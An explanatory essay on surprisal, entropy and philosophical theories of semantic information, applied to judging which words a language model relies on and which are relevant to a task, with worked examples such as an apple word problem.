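# Surprisal and task relevance in judging which inputs a model relies on

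## What are surprisal, reliance and relevance?

Surprisal measures how improbable an event was. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers who study language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) calculate it for words. The less likely the preceding text made a word, the higher its surprisal. A model relies on a word if replacing it with another word would change the output. A word is relevant to a task if the correct answer depends on it, whether or not a model relies on it.

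Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is compared with the other words that could have appeared in its place, while reliance measures how much the output would change if another word replaced it. A word can score high on either measure and zero on the other. People who try to explain a model's output often infer reliance from surprisal. When a prompt of ordinary English contains one very odd word, they assume that word produced the response, which is sometimes true.

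### Frequency and surprisal

Language models read text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Common words are usually a single token, while uncommon ones are often several. In an example vocabulary from Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is one token but "bestest" is more than one.

Frequency is how often an item occurs in a reference collection, regardless of context. For example, "the" makes up about 6% of the words in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, and "polyphonic" about two in a million, according to its chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026).

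Surprisal brings in the context. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of an item's probability given its context, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | context)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 therefore gives 2 bits, and 1/1024 gives 10, because 1024 is 2¹⁰. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a word that spans several tokens is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. As an invented example, suppose a model reads the name "Xanthippe" as three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/1024, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. The name then has 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 bits, most of them from the first token, because the rest of the name is fairly easy to guess once it has begun.

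A word can be rare in general but predictable in context. "Xanthippe" hardly ever occurs in English, but its surprisal is low after "Socrates quarrelled with his wife" because it is the obvious continuation. Conversely, "the" is one of the most common words in English, but it has very high surprisal directly after another "the".

How closely surprisal tracks word frequency in practice depends on the model. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, computed the surprisal of 15,155 metaphorical words in English sentences with the eight sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. The rank correlation between surprisal and rarity (the negative logarithm of frequency) ranged from 0.40 to 0.61 and was lower for larger models. Early in the smallest model's training it briefly reached 0.95, so the model's probabilities at that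 stage reflected little more than word counts. Surprisal scores from a small or barely trained model are therefore closer to a measure of frequency than the term "surprisal" suggests.

Low surprisal is ambiguous too. A word may have low surprisal because this context predicts it or, as *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) points out, because it is frequent across many contexts. A word's surprisal also depends on the model used to compute it. The true probabilities of English are unknown, so researchers approximate them with a language model, as *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) does explicitly.

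### Entropy belongs to the position

Entropy is the expected surprisal at a position, before the item there is known. Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a borrowed example of a race between eight horses. The favourite has a probability of 1/2 of winning, the next three have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the four outsiders have 1/64 each. Weighting each horse's surprisal by its probability and summing gives an entropy of 2 bits. This entropy is the same whichever horse wins, but the surprisal of the result is 1 bit if the favourite wins and 6 bits if an outsider does.

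In text, likewise, entropy belongs to a position and surprisal to the word that fills it. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses the opening "The capital of France is". A competent model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris", so entropy is low. If the next word is "Tokyo" instead, its surprisal is high. (Katz also notes that calling a model "surprised" has only this technical sense and implies no feeling.) Entropy can also be high without any one outcome being unusually surprising: if all eight horses in a race have equal chances, entropy is 3 bits and so is the surprisal of every possible result. The entropy at a position is a poor guide to how surprising the next word will be. *Can Entropy Explain Successor Surprisal Effects in Reading?* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.45 between the two in the Natural Stories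 Corpus, a collection of English narratives.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. For a single token it is 2 raised to that token's surprisal, so a token with probability 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on new text. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. The model that also used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109. Two words of context therefore lowered the average surprisal from about 9.9 to 6.8 bits per word.

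### What the correct answer depends on

Here is a small arithmetic problem:

*Xanthippe had 15 apples and did not sell 6 of them. How many did she sell?*

If we read this as an ordinary school math problem, she sold the rest, so the answer is 15 − 6 = 9. We can see what that answer depends on by changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| No change | 9 |
| "Xanthippe" becomes "Mary" | 9 |
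| "apples" becomes "pears" | 9 |
| "15" becomes "20" | 14 |
| "not" disappears | 6 |

The name is surely the least probable word in the problem, but it doesn't affect the answer. The answer does depend on "not", which is one of the most common words in English and very likely after "and did".

Relevance depends on the question and on the rest of the input. If the question were "Who had the apples?", the name would be the answer and neither number would matter. If "not" is removed, the problem states that Xanthippe sold 6 apples, so changing 15 to 20 no longer affects the answer. Tests of relevance and reliance therefore change one input and hold everything else fixed.

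### What a given model uses

The table describes the problem but not how a model solves it. A crude model might find the two numbers in a problem and subtract the smaller from the larger. It would correctly answer 9, but it would still answer 9 if "not" were deleted, so it doesn't rely on "not" even though the word is relevant to the task. A model that answered 9 for Xanthippe and 8 for Mary would have the opposite fault of relying on the name, which is irrelevant.

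A model relies on an input for an output if replacing the input with a stated alternative, with all else fixed, would change that output. Whether the model counts as relying on the input can depend on the alternative chosen. For example, replacing "15" with "20" should change the output, but replacing it with "fifteen" should not. Making such a replacement is an intervention, which means setting an input or internal state to a chosen value to see what changes, instead of observing what it occurs with.

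*Variable names provide priors* (2026) describes an intervention of this kind, which swapped the names of variables in tasks where language models had to predict numbers. The predictions moved in the direction the names implied in 2,302 of 2,500 combinations of model and task. Among the five models, the count ranged from 375 of 500 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 497 of 500 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Most tests on word problems record accuracy instead, which needs careful interpretation. The problems are now easy for models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, which gave acceptable answers to about 98% of those in three standard collections, according to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025). In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), Xu, Uemura and colleagues rewrote 248 such problems, changing only the names in one version and only the numbers in another. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 96.4% on the originals,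 94.7% with new names and 81.5% with new numbers. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.0%, 96.3% and 94.4%.

The larger drop in accuracy does not necessarily show greater reliance. When the numbers change, the correct answer changes too, so a model that stays right has changed its output, which shows that it relies on the numbers. A model that used them perfectly would show no drop. A wrong answer could come from a model that ignored the new number and repeated a remembered solution, or from one that used the number and then miscalculated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, Xu and colleagues classed most errors as arithmetic, which points to miscalculation. Changing the names leaves the correct answer the same, so any real loss of accuracy means that some outputs changed when they should not have. A loss of 1.7 points is small enough that it could be noise.

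An earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It changed names and numbers together and reported a drop in accuracy across 25 models. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger, which explained about half of those 8 cases.

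Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models can rely on irrelevant names. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, they asked models about veiled insults in a well-known Chinese television drama, then renamed the characters consistently and kept the dialogue and the characters' roles. On 508 questions, the accuracy of Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, perhaps because the original names had helped it recall the plot. The accuracy of a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task went from 63.4% to 64.1%, though some of its individual answers may have changed, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Unfamiliar details can also lower accuracy in arithmetic. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) moved word problems into unfamiliar cultural settings with the same logic, and accuracy fell by between 0.3% and 5.9%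 across 14 models.

The way a number is written can affect a model's answer. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote the same quantities as decimals, fractions, words or converted units. One model, Mistral Small 4, got only 69.9% of the unit-converted problems right, and 265 of its errors were off by an exact power of ten. But much of the apparent failure in other notations came from a grading program that could not read one form of scientific notation, so a change in the recorded answer does not always mean that the model's answer changed.

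Reliance is therefore a property of a particular model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied the same changes to 100 word problems and found that GPT-4o-mini was the only model it tested that collapsed when given distracting context.

Attribution means scoring each part of an input for its contribution to an output. Many methods do this by comparing the actual input with a baseline, which can be a single reference input or a distribution of inputs, and the choice of baseline can decide the ranking. If a model solves the apple problem correctly, the number 15 shifts its answer by 5 relative to a baseline of 20 apples, and the presence of "not" shifts it by 3, so the number ranks first. With a baseline of 16 apples, the number shifts the answer by only 1, so "not" ranks first. Both rankings are correct for their baselines.

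### From improbable to important

People do ask whether surprisal amounts to importance. A LessWrong post, *Word importance in text ⇐ conditional information of the token in the context*, compares two sentences in which somebody opens the door and sees either a cat or a UFO. "UFO" carries more information in Shannon's sense and also seems more important, and the post raises the possibility that the first explains the second. The same association appears in practical tools. *Glitter* (2026), a program that displays the surprisal of words in administrative texts, comes with the explanation that low-entropy texts are easier to follow but may seem "less informative". That is reasonable as a remark about redundancy, but it can easily lead to the idea that predictable words contribute nothing.

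Spelled out, the inference has four lines:

1. The input is improbable.
2. So it is informative.
3. So it carries content.
4. So the model relies on it.

"Xanthippe" satisfies the first three lines of the inference because it is improbable, has many bits of surprisal, and tells us who had the apples. The inference fails at the last line because a model can work out the number of apples without using the name. A random string of characters would fail at the third line.

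If "informative" just means "high in surprisal", the move from 1 to 2 is true by definition. The move from 2 to 3 then requires that a less probable message have more content, and theories of content disagree about whether it does. The move from 3 to 4 raises the question of when a system uses the information it receives. One can also go straight from 1 to 4 by asking how much we can infer mathematically about an input's influence from its rarity. Attribution methods supply much of the evidence for 4, so a method whose scores rise with rarity alone would make the inference look sound when it isn't.

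Shortening prompts by deleting the predictable words depends on the whole inference. So does treating the uncertain steps in a model's written reasoning as the important ones, though this uses entropy in place of surprisal. We can test whether 4 is true where 1 is by looking at what models do with rare inputs, and we can test the converse assumption, that whatever fails 1 also fails 4, by looking at predictable inputs that models rely on. Where an explainer is right to single out the unusual input, some further premise must connect 1 with 4, and that premise determines how much we can conclude from rarity.

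## Does a less probable message say more?

Shannon did not equate information with content. His problem was to reproduce at one place a message selected at another, and to do it efficiently, which means giving short codes to probable messages and long codes to improbable ones. An engineer designing such a code needs to know how often people send each message, but not what any of them means. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, accepted the consequence that a message heavy with meaning and pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information. If a telegraph office sends "The bridge is out" and "Grix the zub is" once each in every 1,024 messages, both have 10 bits.

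Weaver added that the engineering might still matter to the study of meaning, and philosophers have since disagreed about how. Isaac (2018) argues that Shannon's theory already implicitly contains an adequate theory of content, but most others have thought that something must be added to it.

### The probability of the words and the probability of their truth

Surprisal uses the probability that certain words will occur, while the best-known theory of semantic information (information in the sense of content) uses the probability that what a sentence states is true. The two probabilities can be very different. "I have read the terms and conditions" is a common sentence that is seldom true. "Xanthippe was less than nine feet tall" may never have appeared in print before, but nobody would doubt it. Rewording a sentence can also change its surprisal without changing the circumstances in which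 it is true. For example, "The bridge is kaput" has a higher surprisal than "The bridge is out."

Even if a theory shows that sentences less likely to be true have more content, it doesn't follow that sentences with less likely words have more content.

### Content as what a sentence rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) worked out the first detailed theory of this kind in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They identify the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds it excludes. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, in a language with a small fixed vocabulary. Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and whether each is young or old. It has 64 possible results.

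With a single inhabitant there are two atomic sentences, "a is male" and "a is young", and four possible worlds: a young man, an old man, a young woman and an old woman. Let p(s) be the probability that sentence s is true before there is any evidence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel mean a logical probability, not a frequency, and the simplest version gives every world the same weight. They then define two measures:

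cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

| Sentence | Worlds excluded | p | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or not male | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a is male or young (or both) | 1 of 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| a is male | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a is male and young | 3 of 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| a is male and not male | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The formula for inf looks exactly like the one for surprisal, but the probability in it is that of the sentence's truth.

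There are two measures because our intuitions about amounts of information conflict. "a is male" excludes the young woman and the old woman, and "a is young" excludes the old man and the old woman. The first measure, cont, counts the old woman only once, so the second sentence adds only 1/4 to the first. But knowing whether somebody is male doesn't help us tell whether they are young, so it also seems that each sentence should contribute as much as it would alone. On the second measure it does, and each adds 1 bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that there are at least two concepts of amount of information, and kept both.

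On either measure, a sentence has content if and only if it might be false, because only then does it exclude something. In a fixed context, the less probable of two sentences always has more content.

When the context varies, this no longer holds for cont. The amount that a sentence h adds to what we already know, e, is p(e) × (1 − p(h given e)). Suppose a census-taker starts out knowing nothing and learns that a is male. This report had a probability of 1/2 and adds 1/2. Later, when she knows everything about a and b, she learns that c is a young man. This report had a probability of 1/4 but adds only 1/16 × 3/4 = 3/64, because the earlier reports had excluded most of the 64 worlds. Measured by inf, the later report adds more, 2 bits compared with 1. So the measure we choose can determine whether the less probable of two reports says more.

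Carnap and Bar-Hillel also give an example that shows a problem with scoring the parts of a text one by one. Six yes-or-no properties give 64 kinds of person. One sentence narrows a person down to 32 kinds and another to a second set of 32, with only one kind in both sets. Each sentence has 1 bit by itself, but together they have 6. If the sentences are scored in order, whichever comes second gets 5 of the 6 bits, even though the two are equally specific.

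### Too informative to be true

The contradiction in the last row of the table is a problem for this theory. It is false in every possible world, so it excludes all of them and gets the maximum on both measures. As Floridi notes in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, the theory gives "a triangle has four sides" more content than "the earth has only one moon".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a contradiction is highly informative by their definition. It asserts too much, making it "too informative to be true", as they put it. They replied that information in their sense does not have to be true, so even a false sentence is highly informative if it asserts a great deal.

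The other end of the scale is odd too, because "17 × 19 = 323" is true in every possible world and so has no content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defend this by relating content to an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, but they grant that the same sentence may contain a lot of psychological information for a particular person. That concession matters for any reader who has to work things out. On the ordinary reading of the apple problem, "She sold 9" follows from the text and so adds nothing, even though it is the answer the reader was asked to find.

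### Must information be true?

Several writers had patched the theory by giving contradictions a value of zero or by excluding them in advance. Floridi thinks the fault is deeper. In his view false information is not information at all, in the way that a false policeman is not a policeman. He replaces probability with a measure of how far a sentence is from the actual situation, Θ, which runs from −1 to 1:

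informativeness = 1 − Θ²

For a sentence that is true but not fully precise, Θ is the share of possible situations that it fits. In the census with 64 worlds, a true sentence that fits 63 of them has a Θ of 0.98 and an informativeness of only 0.03, while one that fits 15 has a Θ of 0.23 and an informativeness of 0.95. A tautology fits every situation, so its Θ is 1 and its informativeness is 0. A complete and correct description has a Θ of 0 and an informativeness of 1. For a false description, Θ is negative, and its size is the share of claims that are wrong. One mistake in six gives a Θ of −1/6 and an informativeness of 0.97. Floridi resolves the paradox by assigning contradictions a Θ of −1, which gives them an informativeness of 0.

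The formula gives a high score to a nearly correct falsehood, which isn't information by Floridi's definition, so he has to distinguish informativeness from information. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) shows why the distinction is sensible. A caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. A forecast of 201 guests is false, but it is far more useful to the caterer than a true forecast of between 100 and 200.

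On this account, a false sentence carries no information, however improbable it was, so improbability is not sufficient for information. Some improbability is necessary, though, because a sentence that could not have been false also carries no information. Among true sentences, those that exclude more possibilities are still more informative.

The scores depend on how many attendances we count as possible. If the hall holds at most 250 people, the forecast of 100 to 200 fits 101 of 251 possible attendances and scores 0.84. If it holds 1,000, the same forecast scores 0.99. Counting wrong claims also doesn't measure how close 201 is to 200. Floridi accepts that the grades may be partly a matter of convention outside simple formal languages.

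A rival group of theories measures information by truthlikeness, or closeness to the complete truth about some subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Frické, Cevolani and D'Alfonso as proponents. These theories also avoid the paradox without using probabilities, but they allow false sentences to have information, sometimes more than their true negations. This seems right for the caterer, who would learn almost nothing from the true statement that there will not be exactly 201 guests.

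Whether information must be true is disputed. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, argues that it must. Fetzer and Dodig-Crnkovic have objected, and Sequoiah-Grayson has defended him. Primiero has built a logic of becoming informed that relies on proof instead of truth. Adriaans, in *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information*, asks whether the established mathematical definitions need a truth requirement at all. There may be no single right answer. Shannon doubted that one concept of information could serve every purpose, and Allo has developed that idea into a defence of pluralism.

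A truth requirement is poorly suited to finding out what affects an answer. A false statement in a prompt can change a model's output as much as a true one, and the apple problem describes a sale that never took place. Floridi's view addresses a different question, what it takes to be informed, so this is not an objection to it.

### Relevance needs a question

None of these measures distinguishes useful from useless content. In the apple problem, the irrelevant name excludes possibilities just as the numbers do. Floridi (2007), in *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, concedes that theories of information had not covered this distinction and offers an account of relevance based on questions.

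On the simplest definition, information is relevant to a person if it answers a question she asks. If Mary asks when the train to London leaves, "13.15" is relevant to her. Floridi allows for degrees of relevance by multiplying the probability that she would ask the question by the probability that the information would answer it adequately. But people often don't know what to ask. Suppose Mary's meeting has been cancelled and there is only a 2% chance that she would think to check. The relevance of this news would be at most 0.02, even though she would certainly want it.

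Considering whether she would have asked if she had known the answer doesn't fix the problem, because somebody who knows the answer has no need to ask. This puzzle goes back to Plato's *Meno*. Floridi's final version instead considers whether she would ask if she knew there might be some news about the meeting. He compares this to a sealed envelope, or to an email program's notice that a message has arrived. *Relevant Information and Relevant Questions* (2014) finds problems in this analysis too, and separates the need to ask the right questions from the ability to ask them.

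The formula does not include improbability, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for relevance in this sense. If the London train leaves at 13.15 every day, the station clerk's answer of "13.15" is very predictable, but it is still what Mary needs. An astonishing fact about the clerk's holiday would be far less predictable, but she doesn't need it.

Floridi treats relevance as a relation to a person's interests and holds that misinformation can't be relevant. Task relevance instead concerns what the correct answer depends on, so a false premise can be relevant to a task. This is closer to a definition Floridi quotes from Subramanian and colleagues, in which something is irrelevant to a task if changing it would not unacceptably change the appropriate response. Both kinds of relevance depend on a question, which a surprisal score does not include.

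### What a signal guarantees

Unlike the theories so far, which are about sentences, Fred Dretske's applies to anything that can be a sign of something else, such as a fingerprint, a ringing phone or a fuel gauge. As Dretske (1983) explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, his theory starts from the difference between the amount of information and its content. A throw of a fair die generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, whichever face comes up, so a 3 and a 5 carry the same amount of information but have different content. We can average amounts across many signals, but there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

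Dretske defines a signal's content by what the signal guarantees about its source. A signal carries the information that P if P has probability 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading guarantees that there is some.

Suppose a car has petrol 99% of the time and a perfect gauge shows "not empty" exactly then. That reading has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits and guarantees that there is petrol. Now suppose the needle of a broken gauge jumps at random among 1,024 equally likely positions. Each reading has a surprisal of 10 bits and guarantees nothing about the tank. A signal can therefore be improbable without having content. A signal with content must be less than certain, because one that was certain to occur could not make anything more probable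 than it already was, but it can still be 99% probable.

However, a signal can't guarantee a fact with higher surprisal than its own. If a signal guarantees a fact, it never occurs without that fact, so the fact must be at least as probable as the signal. The "not empty" reading is too common to guarantee a one-in-a-thousand event. A rare enough signal could guarantee one, but whether it does depends on how the signal is connected to the source.

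Content also depends on what the receiver knows. In Dretske's chess example, someone who hears that a knight is not on one square learns that it is on another, provided they know that the rest of its possible squares are occupied. A remark may also carry information beyond what it means. When Herman says he won't come to the party, his words mean only that, but they may carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he speaks English. Similarly, "The bridge is kaput" has more surprisal than "The bridge is out", but any extra information it carries is presumably about the speaker, since the bridge is in the same state either way.

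Dretske's requirement of certainty has attracted the most criticism. He defends it with three arguments. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made each of two independent facts 91% probable would carry the information that each holds but not that both do, since the probability of both is only 83%. Second, a message could get lost in a series of good copies as small uncertainties accumulated. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, you still don't know that the one you have drawn is red.

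These are good reasons if the aim is to explain knowledge, as Dretske's was. But Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the requirement is a mistake, and very few real signals meet it. Even a doorbell doesn't guarantee a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away.

### Changing the probabilities

Brian Skyrms does not require the guarantee. For him, a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Scarantino develops the same idea in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), with an example in which a source can be in state A, B, C or D, each with a probability of 0.25. A signal changes these probabilities to 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. Dividing each new probability by the old one and taking the base-2 logarithm gives about −1.8, 1.7, −1.8 and −2.1 bits. Each figure is the pointwise mutual information between the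 signal and the corresponding state. On Skyrms's account, the four figures together are the signal's content.

Scarantino objects that such a list omits both the states its figures belong to and the final probabilities. Without the states, two signals about entirely different subjects could have the same content. The final probabilities matter because an alarm call that raises the probability of an eagle from 0.1% to 5% supplies 5.6 bits in favour of an eagle, but an eagle is still unlikely. Scarantino's own definition therefore includes the states, the changes and the final probabilities.

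A signal's probability does not measure its content. If a monkey sneezes as rarely as it gives the alarm call, the sneeze has just as much surprisal, but it does not change the probability of an eagle and so carries no information about eagles. Predictable signals can also be informative. Suppose there is a fire one night in a thousand, and a smoke alarm sounds in 99% of fires and at no other time. Silence is then almost certain, with a surprisal of about 0.001 bits, but it lowers the probability of fire from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, a change of −6.6 bits. As in Dretske's account, only a signal that was certain to occur must be uninformative.

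This approach makes information common, which suits biology and psychology, but it has its own difficulties. One is that if a signal's content is whatever it does to the probabilities, it is hard to see how the signal could ever be false. *Propositional content in signalling systems* finds this problem in Skyrms's account and proposes that content is the information a signal would carry at the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, see a tension between Skyrms's description of information flowing through networks and the quantity he measures.

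Scarantino describes the information in a signal as an opportunity to learn, which a receiver may or may not take. A vervet monkey that sleeps through an alarm call learns nothing from it, even though the call makes it more probable that an eagle is near. Some theories therefore require that a receiver use the information.

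## When does a system use the information it receives?

One way to test whether a system uses its information about something is to break the connection between them and see whether the system fares worse. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this test to define semantic information. They call any statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings syntactic information, whether or not it has any significance. Semantic information is the part the system needs to keep existing.

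### Breaking the connection

To apply the definition, we first choose a system, an environment and a period of time, such as food-storing birds, the forests they live in, and one year. At the start of the year, each combination of a bird's state (including its memories) and a forest's state (including where the food is) has some probability. Each combination then develops naturally until the year ends.

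We also need a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's final state. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bird's atoms make a living bird, so if the entropy is high, the bird is probably dead. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. They concede that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the function would not detect a change from one to the other.

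Then comes the scrambling. Every bird keeps its memories and every forest keeps its food, but we pair birds with forests at random. In symbols, the joint probability p(x, y) of system state x and environment state y becomes p(x) × p(y), so neither state tells us anything about the other. The value of the information is the loss of viability that results:

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

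This value is high for the birds. They remember where they have hidden food, and in a random forest they can't find it, so more of them die. The value is close to zero for rocks, because about as many crumble to dust within a year if we swap them between fields as if we leave them in place. It is also low for hurricanes over an hour. A hurricane needs constant energy from warm water, but if we move it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it carries on much as before.

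The value of information can be negative. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if we scrambled its information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert think semantic information can be mistaken in this way, which Dretske's guarantee rules out.

### Which bits matter?

Scrambling all the information shows how much it matters in total, but not which parts matter. Suppose food is in one of two equally likely places and an animal knows which. The animal also has 1,000 bits of information about other features of its surroundings that don't affect its survival. Of the 1,001 bits, only the one about the food is semantic. Yet the location of the food has a surprisal of 1 bit, while the particular facts in the other 1,000 bits have an average surprisal of at least 1,000 bits. Judging importance by surprisal would therefore rank the irrelevant facts far above the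 location of the food.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert identify the information that matters by using partial scrambles, which merge some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They look for the scramble that destroys the most correlation without reducing viability. The amount of correlation that remains is the amount of semantic information.

In one simulation, an agent is in a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. An agent that knows where the food is therefore has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. The agent starts in the middle and can eat food that is at most one place away, so it doesn't matter which of the three middle places the food is in. The agent only needs to distinguish the left end, the middle three and the right end, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. This distribution has an entropy of 1.37 bits, so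 about 60% of the agent's information is semantic. The value of those 1.37 bits is much larger, at 22.1 bits of viability, because an agent without them may starve.

There isn't always a unique answer to which information a system uses. If an animal knows about two sources of food but has time to reach only one, scrambling its knowledge of either source won't stop it from finding food as long as its knowledge of the other is intact. Similarly, if a prompt contains the same instruction twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even though deleting both would change the model's behavior.

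The result also depends on the time period we choose. Over one minute, a bird's memory of where it hid its food would be worth about as little as a rock's correlation with its field.

### Whose goal?

We can keep this procedure and replace viability with success at a task. Suppose we have 1,000 versions of the apple problem with different names and numbers. Before a model reads them, we shuffle the names between problems, but we still grade its answers against the original problems. A model that solves these problems correctly will score as well as before, so its information about the names has no value for this task. If we shuffle the numbers instead, the model will solve the wrong problems and its score will drop sharply.

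Some existing definitions judge information by whether it helps achieve a goal. In economics, for example, information is useful if it increases a trader's gains. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that these definitions are useful but object that a scientist assigns the goal. In their view, such information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system itself, whereas an organism already has the goal of continuing to exist.

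They admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function. They defend this choice on the grounds that viability applies to any physical system, that a system can achieve hardly any other goal without continuing to exist, and that scientists may one day be able to derive the function from the system's own dynamics. These reasons make viability a less arbitrary choice than most.

Viability is the wrong measure for explaining a language model's answers. A model stays intact whether or not it gets the apple problem right, so by that measure the numbers in the problem would have no more value to it than the field has to the rock. Task relevance presupposes a task, and it doesn't matter that we set it.

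Measuring a model's success at a task can miss some of the information it relies on. Suppose a model uses the name in a problem to choose between two equally good ways of phrasing its answer. Shuffling the names would change many of its outputs but none of its scores, because the model relies on the names only for its wording.

### A history of success

Teleosemantics, whose proponents include Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, derives the goal from evolutionary history. On this view, roughly, a state carries semantic information about something if natural selection favoured the state because the two often occurred together in the past. For example, a frog flicks out its tongue when it sees a small black spot. Evolution favoured this response because such spots were often flies, and eating flies helped frogs survive. The spot therefore means a fly to the frog. If somebody throws a black pellet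 past the frog, the spot still means a fly, so the frog is mistaken.

This leaves room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a theory that equated representing something with carrying information about it, in Dretske's sense, would rule out misrepresentation.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert make two objections to teleosemantics. It covers only things that have evolved, which leaves out most artificial systems. It also makes meaning depend on the past, so two physically identical systems could differ in what their states mean. Philosophers illustrate the second objection with Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. He has no evolutionary history, so on a strict version of the theory his states mean nothing.

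Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, widens the relevant history to include learning from feedback and behaviour that has helped an organism to persist. A system has a task function if it produces some outcome robustly and one of these processes has stabilised that behaviour. The correlations that count are those that explain how the system succeeds. Black spots presumably also correlate with warm weather, but flicking its tongue feeds the frog because the spots correlate with flies. Shea thinks such explanations work so widely because selection and learning favour robust outcomes, and relying on correlations is a good way to achieve them. He accepts that Swampman has no task functions at first but can acquire them as he learns and survives.

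This version is easier to apply to language models than the evolutionary one, since training is a kind of learning from feedback. But models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it isn't always obvious which success we should explain.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks the link to success is a mistake. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, and the map is part of the reason. It would be odd to say that they have a map only when they read it correctly. Yetman therefore requires only that the information enable robust behaviour, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. This seems right for judging reliance, since a model relies on a word that leads it to the wrong answer just as much as on one that leads it to the right answer.

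### What a probe can and cannot show

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these ideas into tests for language models. She divides a model into an upstream part, which converts the text into numbers called activations, and a downstream part, which converts the activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, if they meet three criteria. They must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a complete definition.

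Researchers usually check for information with a probe, a separate program that they train to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a probe on Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello, might predict the state of one square. If its predictions are accurate, the activations must contain information about that square.

A model may not use the information that a probe can recover from its activations. The probe is trained to find one property, while the downstream part of the model has learned to do something else and may ignore that property. Suppose a model reads the apple problem and replies with only a number. A probe might recover "Xanthippe" from the model's activations every time, even if replacing that name with "Mary" would never change the answer, 9. If the activations preserve the whole text, a good enough probe could decode every fact about it,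 including how many times it uses the letter "e".

Yetman makes the same point with the map. It carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate. Yetman also mentions using the map to soak up spilled milk, an effect that doesn't depend on the information it carries. Similarly, crude damage to a model's activations can change its output without showing that the model was using any particular piece of information. Harding therefore proposes an intervention that removes what the activations carry about one property and leaves them otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, that is evidence that it was using the removed information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) applies a similar test to beliefs by checking whether a model's answers get worse as the apparent belief becomes less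 accurate.

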